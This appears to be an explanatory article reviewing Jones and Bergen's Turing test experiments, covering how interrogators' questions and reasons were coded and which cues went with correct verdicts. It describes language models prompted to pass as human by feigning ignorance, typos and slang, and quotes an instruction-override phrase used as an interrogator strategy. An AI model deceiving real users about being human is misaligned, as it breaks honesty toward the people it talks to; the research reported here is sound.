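# What interrogators relied on in Benjamin Bergen's Turing test studies

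## The experiments and how questions and reasons were sorted

In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human through written conversation alone. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. Turing meant the game as a practical replacement for the question of whether machines can think. He imagined interrogators asking fairly intellectual questions about arithmetic, chess or poetry. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes, which has since become the customary length of a game.

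Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at UC San Diego, ran three sets of Turing tests between 2023 and 2026. Besides counting how often the machines passed, they sorted the interrogators' questions and the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that every game in Turing's format needs one machine and two people, and that both people bring assumptions about what only humans can do. An interrogator who opens with a sum expects people and machines to handle sums differently, and one who asks for a joke expects a similar difference in humour. The questions and reasons are therefore evidence of what ordinary people think is hard to imitate, whether or not the machine wins.

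### Three sets of experiments

The rules barely changed from one experiment to the next. Players chatted in a window that looked like an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator wrote first, nobody could send two messages in a row, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the interrogator gave a verdict and a confidence rating, with a box for explaining the decision in their own words. The software delayed the AI's replies because an instant answer would have revealed that it was a machine. In the controlled two-party study, the delay was about 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for "reading" and "thinking", so a 30-character reply took at least about ten seconds.

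The earliest experiment ran on a public website, which Jones and Bergen described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Volunteers found it through social media, received no pay and could play as often as they liked. In this two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or AI. 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games in which the interrogator had met only AI witnesses three times in a row, often because no other human was online, and 11 more in which the interrogator knew the witness personally. That left 4,730 games for analysis.

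Most of the AI witnesses in the public study ran on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and some on the older GPT-3.5. They differed mainly in their prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. One witness was much more primitive. ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that matches patterns in the user's messages and fills in stock replies, in this version following a script that imitates a psychotherapist. It served as a check on the interrogators: if they could not spot ELIZA, then a good score for GPT-4 would mean little. The best GPT-4 prompt achieved a success rate of 49.7%, meaning that interrogators judged it human in about half of its games, while real humans managed 66%. (The first version that Jones and Bergen posted, in October 2023, had 41% for the best prompt. The higher figure belongs to the version that Jones and Bergen published in June 2024 at NAACL,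 a computational linguistics conference.)

Anyone could join through the open website, and some volunteers did not try very hard to play their role. A few human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun. For the second experiment, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, one of human witnesses and four of interrogators, who faced GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Each participant played once. The researchers also preregistered their hypotheses, which means they put them on public record in advance. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for the human witnesses.

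Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a round with undergraduates in a later version of the same study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. In that round, interrogators judged the newer GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and actual humans 71% of the time.

The third set of experiments returned to Turing's original format, the three-party test. The interrogator had a split screen with a human on one side and an AI on the other, and had to pick the human. This should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person rather than with a general idea of how people write. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 paid participants from Prolific. Each played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as witness, and was not told after each round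 whether the verdict was right. The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA again. Across 1,023 five-minute games, GPT-4.5 did best when given a persona prompt that told it to play a particular kind of young person. Interrogators picked it over the real human 73% of the time. A further experiment used 15-minute games.

### From transcript to tags

Each game produces two texts, the conversation and the interrogator's explanation. A coder first reads the conversation and tags what the interrogator asked or said (the strategies), then reads the explanation and tags the grounds the interrogator gave for the verdict (the reasons). A game can have any number of tags, so one in which the interrogator asked about the weather, then about a childhood memory, then for a joke would have three strategies.

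Sorting questions and reasons separately makes sense because people don't always decide based on what they asked about. An interrogator might ask for the capital of Ethiopia, then decide based on the lack of capital letters in the reply. The strategy would be classed as knowledge, but the reason as style.

The fullest published version of the scheme is the one that Jones and Bergen used for the controlled two-party study. Its individual tags fall into these groups:

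| Group | Example of a strategy | Example of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Asking where the witness lives | (no such group) |
| Situational awareness | Asking what is outside the window | The dialect does not fit the stated location |
| Direct | Asking whether the witness is a bot | (no such group) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Asking for 4 times 28 | The witness is too good at maths |
| Social and emotional | Asking for a joke | The witness seems boring or generic |
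| Linguistic style | (no such group) | The grammar is too perfect |
| Meta | (no such group) | The replies came too slowly |
| Other | Telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions | A hunch |

The reasons are in two lists, one for AI verdicts and one for human verdicts, and several observations appear on both with opposite meanings. An interrogator may take a gap in a witness's knowledge as a sign of AI, because a human ought to know the answer, or as a sign of a human, because a machine would know it. Similarly, one interrogator may read informal writing such as slang as natural, while another reads it as a machine trying too hard. A count of how many interrogators mentioned style therefore doesn't show which style they found convincing.

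One of the games that Jones and Bergen printed can illustrate the procedure. They did not print its tags, so the ones given here are illustrative. The interrogator declared the witness an AI with 100% confidence and wrote: "Long time for responses, wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up." The witness was human. Asking where somebody grew up would be tagged as personal details, a kind of small talk. The complaint about waiting would be tagged "responses too slow", in the meta group. The refusal to name a place fits the tag for rude or defensive witnesses, which includes deflecting questions and belongs to the social and emotional group. The game would therefore have one strategy and two reasons, and because the verdict was wrong, it would lower the average accuracy for questions about personal details.

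The same explanation would be classified differently under the scheme for the three-party studies. There, Jones and Bergen introduced a group called interactional dynamics, which covers the timing and flow of an exchange and whether the witness answers questions or dodges them. One of their examples is the remark that a witness "kept avoiding questions". Both of our interrogator's complaints would presumably fall into this group, so a reason that used to count as social and emotional would no longer do so.

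### Who did the tagging, and how far they agreed

For the public study, Jones and Bergen classified strategies in a sample of 783 games. For reasons, they went through the first 2,000 games by hand and found 709 explanations to classify. Explaining a verdict was optional on the website, so these come only from people who chose to give one. They also seem to come from fairly early in the study. The shares of reasons that concerned style and social traits are identical in the October 2023 version of the paper and the later one, even though the later version has a higher success rate for the best GPT-4 prompt. That suggests the coding was complete before the stronger result came in. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders.

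The controlled study reports how closely its coders agreed. One author and a research assistant each tagged 250 games, including 100 that both tagged so that Jones and Bergen could compare the results. To measure agreement, they took the proportion of each coder's tags that the other also assigned, then averaged the two proportions. If one coder gave a game four tags and the other gave it two of the same four, the proportions would be 0.5 and 1, and the agreement would be 0.75. The average agreement was 0.67 for strategies but only 0.49 for reasons, which means that, on average, about half of the reason tags one coder chose were missing from the other's list.

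That is not a high number, and I would not lean on any fine ranking of individual reasons that depends on it.

Part of the trouble is that some tags nearly coincide. "Too informal" covers forced slang, while "forced persona" covers overuse of words like "mate", and two careful people could easily disagree about which one applies. Both tags belong to linguistic style, though, so this kind of disagreement doesn't change the group's total. The shares for whole groups are probably more reliable than the 0.49 suggests, but the published figures don't include agreement at that level.

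For the three-party studies, Jones and Bergen again classified strategies and reasons, allowing several of each per game. In the main text of their article, they don't identify the coders or report how closely the coders agreed. They had also changed the categories, so a shift in the percentages between 2024 and 2026 could come from the new categories as well as from the interrogators.

### Why the percentages do not line up

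Small talk's share rose from 27% in the public study to 36% in the controlled study and 61% in the three-party studies, but its definition also changed, so the rise may not mean that interrogators became chattier. The public study's scheme listed greetings such as "how are you?" as small talk, and Jones and Bergen dropped them for the controlled study. That change alone should have lowered the share.

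Other changes have the opposite effect. A three-party game contains two conversations, which gives the interrogator twice as many chances to ask about somebody's job or weekend, and one such question is enough to tag the game. The denominators may also differ. The 61% is a share of games, and one game can count towards several groups, so the main strategy groups in Jones and Bergen add up to more than 150%. The wording is ambiguous, but the 27% seems to be a share of all the strategies found in the 783 games, which would make each group's share smaller because the groups would have to add up to 100%.

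Interrogators in a two-party test explain why one witness seemed human or artificial, while those in a three-party test explain why they chose one witness over the other. Their whole reason for choosing witness A may be that "witness B kept avoiding questions." Differences between the witnesses, such as who answered more directly, are easier to notice when the two are typing side by side, and this alone could raise the share of reasons about how the conversation went.

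The accuracy figures need even more care because the odds of guessing correctly varied between studies. Only 793 of the 4,730 games in the public study had a human witness, so always answering "AI" would have been right 83% of the time. In the controlled study, the same strategy would have been right about 75% of the time, since three of the four kinds of witness were machines. In a three-party game, one of the two witnesses is always human, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A question associated with 70% accuracy would therefore be unimpressive in the first two settings but rather good in the third.

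The studies also used different interrogators, with different amounts of practice. Volunteers on the public website learned the witness's identity after every game and could return with a better question, although 47% of them played only once. The Prolific participants in the controlled study had one attempt. The three-party players had four attempts without feedback, but they also spent four rounds as witnesses and may well have borrowed some of the questions they were asked. Comparing strategies or reasons within one paper avoids most of these problems, since the scheme and the format stay fixed.

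## What interrogators asked, and which questions worked

Small talk was the most common approach in all three sets of experiments, while the other groups changed places from study to study:

| Group of strategies | Public study | Controlled two-party study | Three-party studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
| Social and emotional | – | 25% | 50% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23% | 13% | 12% |
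| Situational awareness | 17% | – | 13% |
| Asking directly | – | – | 19% |

A dash means the paper's text gives no percentage. Because the schemes and denominators differ, the order within a column is more reliable than a comparison across a row. Knowledge and reasoning came second in the public study, third in the controlled study and last of these five groups in the three-party studies. Social and emotional questions moved up the order instead. Jones and Bergen don't list them among the three most common groups in the public study, but these questions appeared in half of all games in the three-party studies.

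The public study's percentages may come from an earlier, smaller sample. In the first version, Jones and Bergen gave the same three figures for a sample of 300 games, which later grew to 783. Either the mix of questions hardly changed, or they didn't update the figures.

In the three-party studies, GPT-4o coded the games, using a prompt that contained the scheme and the transcript. Jones and Bergen (2025) justify this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of the later PNAS article, on the grounds that GPT-4o had previously agreed with human coders about as well as human coders agreed with each other. Human agreement on strategies was only 0.67 in the controlled study, so the difference between 13% and 12% is not meaningful.

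Jones and Bergen describe the 12% as a share of games in the results of the PNAS article, but in the discussion they write that only 12% "of participants" asked knowledge and reasoning questions. These figures differ because most interrogators played four games. Twelve per cent of the 1,023 games is about 123, and there were roughly 280 interrogators. The share of interrogators who asked such questions could therefore range from about 11%, if they did so in every game they played, to about 44%, if each did so only once.

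### Which questions went with correct verdicts

Jones and Bergen measured how well a strategy worked by calculating the share of correct verdicts in the games where it was used. If 40 games included a question about the weather and the interrogator was right in 18 of them, the accuracy for weather questions would be 45%. A game with three strategies counts towards the accuracy of all three, so a useless question can score higher because it was asked alongside a good one.

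As a baseline, AI witnesses won 479 of the 1,023 games in the three-party studies, so interrogators were right about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In the controlled study, the results for the four kinds of witness imply an overall accuracy of about 60%.

Three strategies in the controlled study did clearly better than that. Jones and Bergen report 75% accuracy when interrogators asked about human experience, 78% when they asked about logic and maths, and 80% when they accused the witness of being an AI. But an interrogator who called every witness an AI would also have scored about 75%. The samples were also small. Logic and maths was one of seven tags in the knowledge and reasoning group, and the whole group appeared in only about 52 games. If logic and maths appeared in 30 of them, an observed 78% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 89%.

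Rankings of strategies can be unstable, as the public study shows. With 300 games, the best strategies were speaking a language other than English, asking about the time or current events, and asking or accusing the witness directly. With 783 games, Jones and Bergen again named foreign languages, but this time with humour and human experience. Asking about opinions or the weather ranked near the bottom both times, as did asking about daily activities in the final version.

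Some of these strategies have a plausible explanation. Interrogators who switched to another language seem to have reasoned that a fluent reply was more likely to come from a multilingual model than from a stranger who spoke the same language. Questions about the time exposed a fault in the setup. The early prompts gave the time only in UTC, and the models often converted it incorrectly. Jones and Bergen later supplied local times. In the results of the final version, questions about the time are no longer among the top strategies, though the discussion still calls them effective.

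In the three-party studies, interrogators were most accurate when they made strange remarks or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective.

Human experience had therefore gone from one of the best topics to one of the worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that such questions are easy for a model because its training data contain a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. That may well explain why the questions failed in 2025, but not why they had worked before, since GPT-4 had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The newer models may have made better use of it.

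The change of format is another possible explanation. Most witnesses in the public study were AI, so any question that made interrogators more suspicious would tend to raise their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell people from machines. Suppose nearly all witnesses, human or AI, give awkward answers when asked what only a human would know. An interrogator who takes awkwardness as a sign of AI will usually be right in the public study. In a three-party game, one of the two witnesses is always human, so if both give awkward answers, the awkwardness doesn't help the interrogator choose between them. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish this effect from a real improvement in the models.

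### Good questions or good interrogators

Even a stable difference in accuracy would not show that the question caused the correct verdict. For example, people tend to accuse a witness of being a bot once they already suspect it, so the accusation follows from the evidence that decided the game. Asking politely whether the witness is human may be different, because the question itself could have produced the evidence. In the first version of the public study, Jones and Bergen noticed that models often tried too hard to prove their humanity, where a person would have given an offhand answer.

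Skilful interrogators may also choose different questions. Jones and Bergen call the controlled study's strategy data "purely correlational", and in the PNAS article they leave open whether the most successful strategies were effective themselves or were just preferred by people who were good at the game.

The two groups of players in the three-party studies allow a partial test of whether the choice of questions explains accuracy. The San Diego students were right in 61% of their games and the online workers from Prolific in 47%. Students more often asked logic and maths questions, while the workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because Jones and Bergen found that students did better than workers who used the same strategy, for all but one of the strategies. The gaps were largest for logic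 and maths and for current events.

Who asks each question can also affect the rankings. In a hypothetical example, students are right 61% of the time and workers 47%, whatever they ask. If students ask three quarters of the logic questions and workers ask three quarters of the questions about emotions, accuracy will be 57.5% in games with logic questions and 50.5% in games with questions about emotions. Logic questions would appear to be seven percentage points better, although neither type of question affected accuracy.

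It is less clear what the students were better at. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground may have helped, since students could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. The human witnesses were also fellow students, whom they may have recognised more easily than Prolific workers recognise each other. In that case, their advantage would come from being paired with other students rather than from general skill in questioning. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

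### Practice and knowledge of language models

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know how language models work, or who have played many times, ask better questions and judge the answers better. The two versions of the public study had opposite results.

In October 2023, with 1,405 games, Jones and Bergen found no effect of knowledge or the number of games played. They offered two explanations. They had written the prompts to remove familiar signs of a chatbot, such as politeness and perfect spelling, so people who knew those signs well may have been the most surprised by their absence. The sample was also fairly uniform, with many highly educated men in their twenties and thirties who were interested in language models, which would make differences hard to detect.

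Across 4,730 games, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, though Jones and Bergen note that most of the difference was between those who knew nothing and those who knew at least something. Accuracy also rose with the number of games played.

The effect of knowledge is the weaker of the two. Jones and Bergen checked it with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

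d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI witnesses that an interrogator calls AI, the false alarm rate is the share of human witnesses that they call AI, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Somebody who calls everyone an AI has equal rates and a d′ of zero, even if most of their verdicts are right. Jones and Bergen write in the main text that this analysis gave similar results, but in the appendix they report that none of the effects was statistically significant. The appendix sentence may be left over from the first version. If it is correct, people with some knowledge may only have been more inclined to say "AI", rather than better at telling AIs from humans.

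The practice effect is harder to dismiss, because experienced players were better at recognising both humans and machines. However, people chose how often to play, and those who were good at it may have been more likely to come back. Experience also did not always lead players to more successful questions. In the first version, Jones and Bergen found that players began with taboo topics, the weather and the time, then moved towards questions about knowledge and opinions, although opinions were among the least successful topics.

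Later experiments gave little support to either effect. In the controlled study, Jones and Bergen had predicted that people who knew more about language models would be more accurate, but they weren't. Older interrogators did slightly worse. In the three-party studies, knowledge made no difference among the students or the Prolific workers. The Prolific workers improved over their four games as interrogator, without any feedback, but the students did not. Jones and Bergen tested many possible influences on accuracy in each group, so a modest effect in only one group could easily be chance. Of the three studies, only the public one gave feedback between games, and it was also the only one with a strong practice effect.

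### What being able to ask is worth

Having more time to ask questions did not clearly improve interrogators' accuracy. In the 15-minute experiment, where the typical conversation had 22 messages, Prolific workers facing LLaMa with the persona prompt were right 44% of the time, compared with 35% in the five-minute games. That gap is small enough to be chance, and 44% is still no better than guessing. Jones and Bergen also found no relationship between the number of messages in a 15-minute game and the interrogator's accuracy.

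A more direct approach is to use judges who can't ask their own questions. In a displaced Turing test, people judge the witness by reading the transcript of a finished game. In an inverted test, a language model judges instead. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, ran both tests with 500 transcripts from the public study, half with human witnesses and half with AI. They had 109 psychology undergraduates read 50 transcripts each, and gave the same transcripts to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

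The original interrogators were right in 64.8% of these games. The students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. Both models scored below chance because they tended to mistake humans for AI and AI for humans. GPT-4 judged real people to be human only 35% of the time, but judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 71% of the time.

Human readers scored 16 points lower than the original interrogators, which may be because they couldn't ask their own questions. But Rathi and colleagues acknowledged that the gap could instead reflect differences between the two groups, since the interrogators were volunteers from social media and the readers were students.

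Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment in 2025 in *Judging the Judges*, drawing all participants from the same pool of students. In 616 ordinary two-party games, 111 students played mostly against GPT-4o with various prompts. Another 50 students read 50 transcripts each. The researchers ran half of the games, then half of the readings, then the rest of each, so that the date could not explain a difference between the two tasks.

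| Judge | All witnesses | Human witnesses | AI witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Students who read the transcripts | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o reading the transcripts | 49% | 92% | 25% |

The 16-point gap had shrunk to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking may still help, since the range calculated from the reported test runs from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 13. Any advantage seems to lie in catching machines, where the interrogators who asked were 7 points ahead.

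GPT-4o made the opposite mistake from GPT-4 and judged 81% of the witnesses to be human. Nearly two thirds of them were machines, so this greatly lowered its accuracy. With equal numbers of humans and machines, it would have scored about 58%, not far below the student readers. We can't infer much from either model's result about how the stronger models of 2026 would judge.

The readers saw only the answers to somebody else's questions. They couldn't choose the questions, follow up on a suspicious reply, or use any clues from the timing. When readers and interrogators came from the same student body, they may have wanted to ask similar questions, which would make this less of a disadvantage. Their verdicts agreed 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the 2024 experiment.

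Rathi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small gap: interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing, or the models may have become good enough that questioning seldom catches them. The first has some support in the three-party studies, where most interrogators made small talk and few tried the strategies that went with the highest accuracy. To find out whether those strategies would work for everyone, researchers would have to tell interrogators what to ask, which Jones and Bergen suggested doing in 2024.

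## The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts

Whatever interrogators had asked about, they most often explained their verdicts by how the witness wrote. Linguistic style was the largest group of reasons in all three sets of experiments:

| Group of reasons | Public study | Controlled two-party study | Three-party studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
| Social and emotional | 27% | 24% | – |
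| Interactional dynamics | (no such group) | (no such group) | 23% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | – | 10% | – |

A dash again means the paper's text gives no percentage. For the public study, Jones and Bergen write only that few reasons concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the three-party studies, they found that interrogators cited style, the flow of the conversation and social traits such as personality much more often than knowledge and reasoning. Many other interrogators gave only a gut feeling.

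At least some of the drop in style reasons from 43% to 27% probably comes from a change in how reasons were categorized. The controlled study counted a remark about how smoothly the exchange went as "fluency", which was a style tag. The three-party studies give "the conversation went smoother" as an example of interactional dynamics, a separate category.

### Too formal and too informal

In the public study, interrogators called witnesses AI because their messages were too formal or too informal, too long or too short, or had either flawless grammar or mistakes that looked fake. Jones and Bergen conclude that the right style for this setting is subtle and that no single style will convince every interrogator.

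The interrogators may also have been judging different witnesses. The public study had 45 witnesses built on language models, with prompts that differed in personality and in the number of spelling mistakes requested. One interrogator could have been right that a witness was too stiff, and another that a witness used too much slang.

The controlled study is a better test because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shared a single persona prompt. Excluding ELIZA, Jones and Bergen found that the most common reasons for an AI verdict were that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. The most common reasons for a human verdict included an informal tone and errors in spelling and grammar. Some of the human verdicts were about real people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that interrogators interpreted much the same style in opposite ways.

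Jones and Bergen had already tried to prevent complaints about forced personas. Their prompt, which they had revised in response to earlier transcripts and verdicts, banned dated slang such as "mate" and "innit" and warned against too many abbreviations, especially early in the conversation. A forced persona was still among the top complaints, although some of the witnesses accused of it may have been human.

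The complaints also seem to depend on the prompt. In the 2025 experiment with students who questioned witnesses or read transcripts, Rathi and colleagues found that the usual complaints about style were a weird tone, formality and perfect grammar. One GPT-4o witness had a prompt that only told it to persuade the interrogator it was human, and students who read its transcripts judged it human 30% of the time. Another had instructions to write informally and make mistakes, and the readers judged it human 84% of the time. The complaints about formality may therefore have come largely from games with the first witness.

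People often disagreed even when judging the same transcript. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 among the readers and 0.43 between the readers and the original interrogators. Rathi and colleagues conclude that judges may use similar cues, but that the cues are too subjective to separate people from machines reliably.

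### Too bland, too polite, trying too hard

When interrogators gave social reasons for an AI verdict, they most often said that the witness was boring and generic or gave replies that no human would give in that situation. Jones and Bergen suggest that training may be responsible, because a language model learns to continue a text in a likely way and is then trained further to avoid controversial opinions. Its answers may therefore be typical of people in general but lack the quirks of any one person. Somebody who gives the most popular answer to every question soon seems odd, even if no single answer, such as naming a very popular film as a favourite, is suspicious.

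Judges could still mistake a human with quirks for an AI. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, one of the students' human witnesses talked about Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends. The judge was 100% confident that the witness was an AI and asked, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving?"

Interrogators also took both excessive politeness and rudeness or defensiveness as signs of AI. Some faulted witnesses for trying too hard to prove they were human. But in one game from the controlled study, an interrogator correctly identified ELIZA as an AI and complained that it "did not put forth any effort to convince me they were human".

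When Rathi and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it gave broadly similar reasons to those people gave. However, it was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar for an AI verdict, and an informal tone or humour for a human one. These reasons resemble a stereotype that chatbots are polite and people are casual, and a casual persona prompt is enough to make a model fit the stereotype of a person. GPT-4o judged the informal GPT-4o witness to be human 95% of the time.

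### Right and wrong verdicts on humans and machines

How often interrogators gave a particular reason for saying "human" may depend on whether the witness really was human. For the public study, Jones and Bergen therefore sorted the reasons by the witness's true identity (human or machine) as well as by the verdict, which gives four cases.

When interrogators mistook an AI witness for a human, they often cited its informal tone, such as slang and abbreviations. They rarely gave this reason when they correctly recognised a real person. They often cited a plausible backstory for real people, but less often for AI witnesses. An interrogator who judged a witness human because of its slang had therefore probably been talking to a machine, especially since most witnesses in the public study were machines.

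The prompts may explain much of this difference. The most successful one included instructions to type mostly in lowercase, swear occasionally and never use a full sentence when a word or two would do. It gave the model little biography beyond a name, a city and a list of languages, and the instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters left little room for more personal detail.

Interrogators also cited slow replies as a reason for judging a witness human, about equally often for people and machines. Jones and Bergen take this as a sign that they had set the artificial delay well. In the controlled study, an interrogator who asked for the capital of Ethiopia was 100% confident that the witness was human, explaining, "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa." The witness was GPT-4, and the wait was the artificial delay.

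When interrogators caught an AI witness, their usual reasons were forced informality, repetitive sentences, blandness and unnatural replies. Interrogators also mistook a real person for a machine in about 270 of the 793 games with human witnesses. Jones and Bergen don't single out any reason as typical of these mistakes, but in individual games interrogators made the same complaints about people as about machines. The judge who objected to the guacamole also found that witness's replies "too robotic". Some interrogators saw through human witnesses who pretended to be an AI, and gave the pretence as their reason for saying "human".

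### Which reasons went with correct verdicts

In the three-party studies, interrogators most often gave reasons based on style. Jones and Bergen found that verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how directly a witness handled questions, as in "Witness B always asks question back", or whether the witness lacked knowledge.

The result for question handling could partly reflect which opponents the interrogators faced. Interrogators were right in 77% of games against ELIZA but 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, so any complaint that came up mainly in ELIZA games would have a high accuracy. ELIZA's therapist script often turns the user's words into another question, which could easily have led interrogators to complain about how it handled questions. ELIZA appeared in 13% of the games, and the article's text doesn't give the reason's accuracy in the others.

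More surprisingly, some interrogators treated a witness's ignorance as a reason to believe it was human. One wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another chose a witness because its error made it seem more human.

This makes sense if interrogators expect a language model to know almost everything. Most people can't name an obscure capital or multiply large numbers in their heads, but a model usually can, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a witness is human and may even suggest the opposite. Jones and Bergen point out that to pass, a model must now pretend not to know things that most people don't know.

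Ignorance is hard to feign well. The prompt in the controlled study told GPT-4 that it was bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, but that doesn't specify which facts an ordinary person would know. Too much ignorance is also risky, since interrogators can take a gap in knowledge as a sign of AI. The three-party result on the accuracy of reasons about knowledge is weaker because interrogators gave these reasons much less often than reasons about style, so it is based on fewer games.

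### Why some interrogators chose ELIZA

ELIZA is the clearest case of a witness passing as human because it did not behave like a modern AI. In the three-party studies, interrogators picked it over a real person in 31 of 133 games, or 23%. They picked GPT-4o without a persona prompt, a far more capable system, in 21%.

Jones and Bergen looked at the conversations in which interrogators judged ELIZA to be human, and found that many had done so because it did not fit their idea of an AI. One explained that "they were sarcastic" and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA has no capacity for humour or contempt, but a stock phrase can easily look like mockery when it answers a sincere question. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that some interrogators may have been careless or gullible.

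Jones and Bergen had noticed something similar in the public study, where ELIZA succeeded 22% of the time. It wasn't wordy or helpful like a typical language model, and its cautious replies gave it few chances to get a fact wrong. Some interrogators also thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI.

If that last explanation is right, people who have already met better AI witnesses should be more easily fooled by ELIZA. Interrogators did judge ELIZA human less often when they met it in their first game (15% of the time) than in later games (about 24%), but there were only 39 of those first games, so the difference could be chance.

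ELIZA did not fool most interrogators. In the controlled study, those who correctly called it an AI mainly cited its unnatural responses and its failure to follow the context. These are probably the same habits that other interrogators took for sarcasm or rudeness. When Prolific workers had 15 minutes instead of five, they chose ELIZA as the human in 17% of games rather than 27%. More time may make its pattern matching easier to notice, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

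### Gut feelings and confidence

Many interrogators in the three-party studies could not explain their choice. They wrote things like "can just tell" or "I don't know why, it feels right". Jones and Bergen take such answers to mean that people can't always put their intuitions into words. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, hunches were also among the leading reasons for both AI and human verdicts. They may have been common in the public study too, but giving a reason was optional, so interrogators with only a hunch could leave the box empty.

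Interrogators could be very confident without a clear reason. One chose GPT-4.5 as the human for its "human vibes" with 87% confidence. The slider in the three-party studies ran from 0%, meaning a total guess, to 100%, meaning certainty, for either witness.

In the controlled study, interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human had a mean confidence of 73%. Jones and Bergen use this to argue that people were not just guessing, even though their verdicts on GPT-4 were no more accurate than guesses. That seems right, since the interrogators believed they had evidence, but high confidence doesn't mean the evidence was good. Of the four example games Jones and Bergen printed, the three verdicts given with 100% confidence were all wrong, and the one correct verdict had 67%. They may have picked striking examples, so the wider pattern matters more.

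In the public study, more confident interrogators were more often right about AI witnesses, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy for human witnesses. In the controlled study, confidence predicted accuracy well for ELIZA and less well for the GPT models. For human witnesses in that study, the most confident interrogators were the most likely to be wrong.

This result could arise if people generally feel surer when they say "AI" than when they say "human". Their confident verdicts would then tend to be right about machines and wrong about people, even if they couldn't judge their own accuracy. The published text doesn't compare confidence in the two verdicts closely enough to test this.

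In the three-party studies, when the AI witness was GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, the surer interrogators were, the less often they had picked the real person. The same habit can't explain this pattern too, because every verdict in those studies calls one witness human and the other AI. Interrogators with no strong impression were more or less guessing, so they would be right about half the time. Those with a strong impression had usually got it from GPT-4.5, which won most of these games.

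Interrogators also estimated their own overall accuracy at the end of the three-party studies. Jones and Bergen found that the students' estimates were related to how well they had done, but the Prolific workers' estimates were not.

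## Whether style and social signals counted for more than intelligence

Jones and Bergen argue that the interrogators' verdicts had little to do with intelligence in the sense Turing had in mind. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Interrogators seldom test knowledge or reasoning (in 12% of three-party games).
2. When they explain a verdict, they mention style and social traits much more often than knowledge or reasoning.
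3. The same language model can pass or fail depending on the character it plays.
4. Therefore, a witness passes mainly by seeming human, and being good at maths or chess is not enough.

The conclusion became broader with each study. In the public study, Jones and Bergen wrote that intelligence, "narrowly conceived, is not sufficient to pass the Turing test". One intelligent machine that fails the test is enough to prove this, and GPT-4 with its worst prompt passed as human in only one of 18 games. In the controlled study, they claimed that style and socioemotional factors "play a larger role" than traditional notions of intelligence. That is harder to establish, because it requires comparing how much each one matters.

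In the PNAS article, Jones and Bergen suggest, as "one interpretation," that the test measures humanlikeness. On this reading, a witness does well by matching the interrogator's idea of what people are like, or by differing from their idea of an AI. This would explain how a machine can beat a real person, since real people don't always match other people's idea of a human. It would also mean that the results could change quickly if people's expectations do.

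Bergen was less cautious when the article came out in May 2026. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he said AI already answers many questions better than people, so "the real issue isn't raw brainpower", and the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He also said the models won by making mistakes like a human would. The experiments don't isolate mistakes from the rest of the persona, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

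The answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. In the PNAS article, Jones and Bergen describe humanlike language and a compelling personality as social, emotional and cultural aspects of intelligence. By that definition, an interrogator who asks for a joke is testing intelligence, and the argument that style and social signals counted for more applies only to knowledge, logic and similar abilities.

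### Clever enough already, or clever to no purpose

Jones and Bergen left open two explanations for why so few interrogators in the public study mentioned knowledge. Models may already be intelligent enough that people have to look for other flaws. Or social and emotional traits may be more noticeable, in which case a socially incompetent machine would fail even if it were intelligent.

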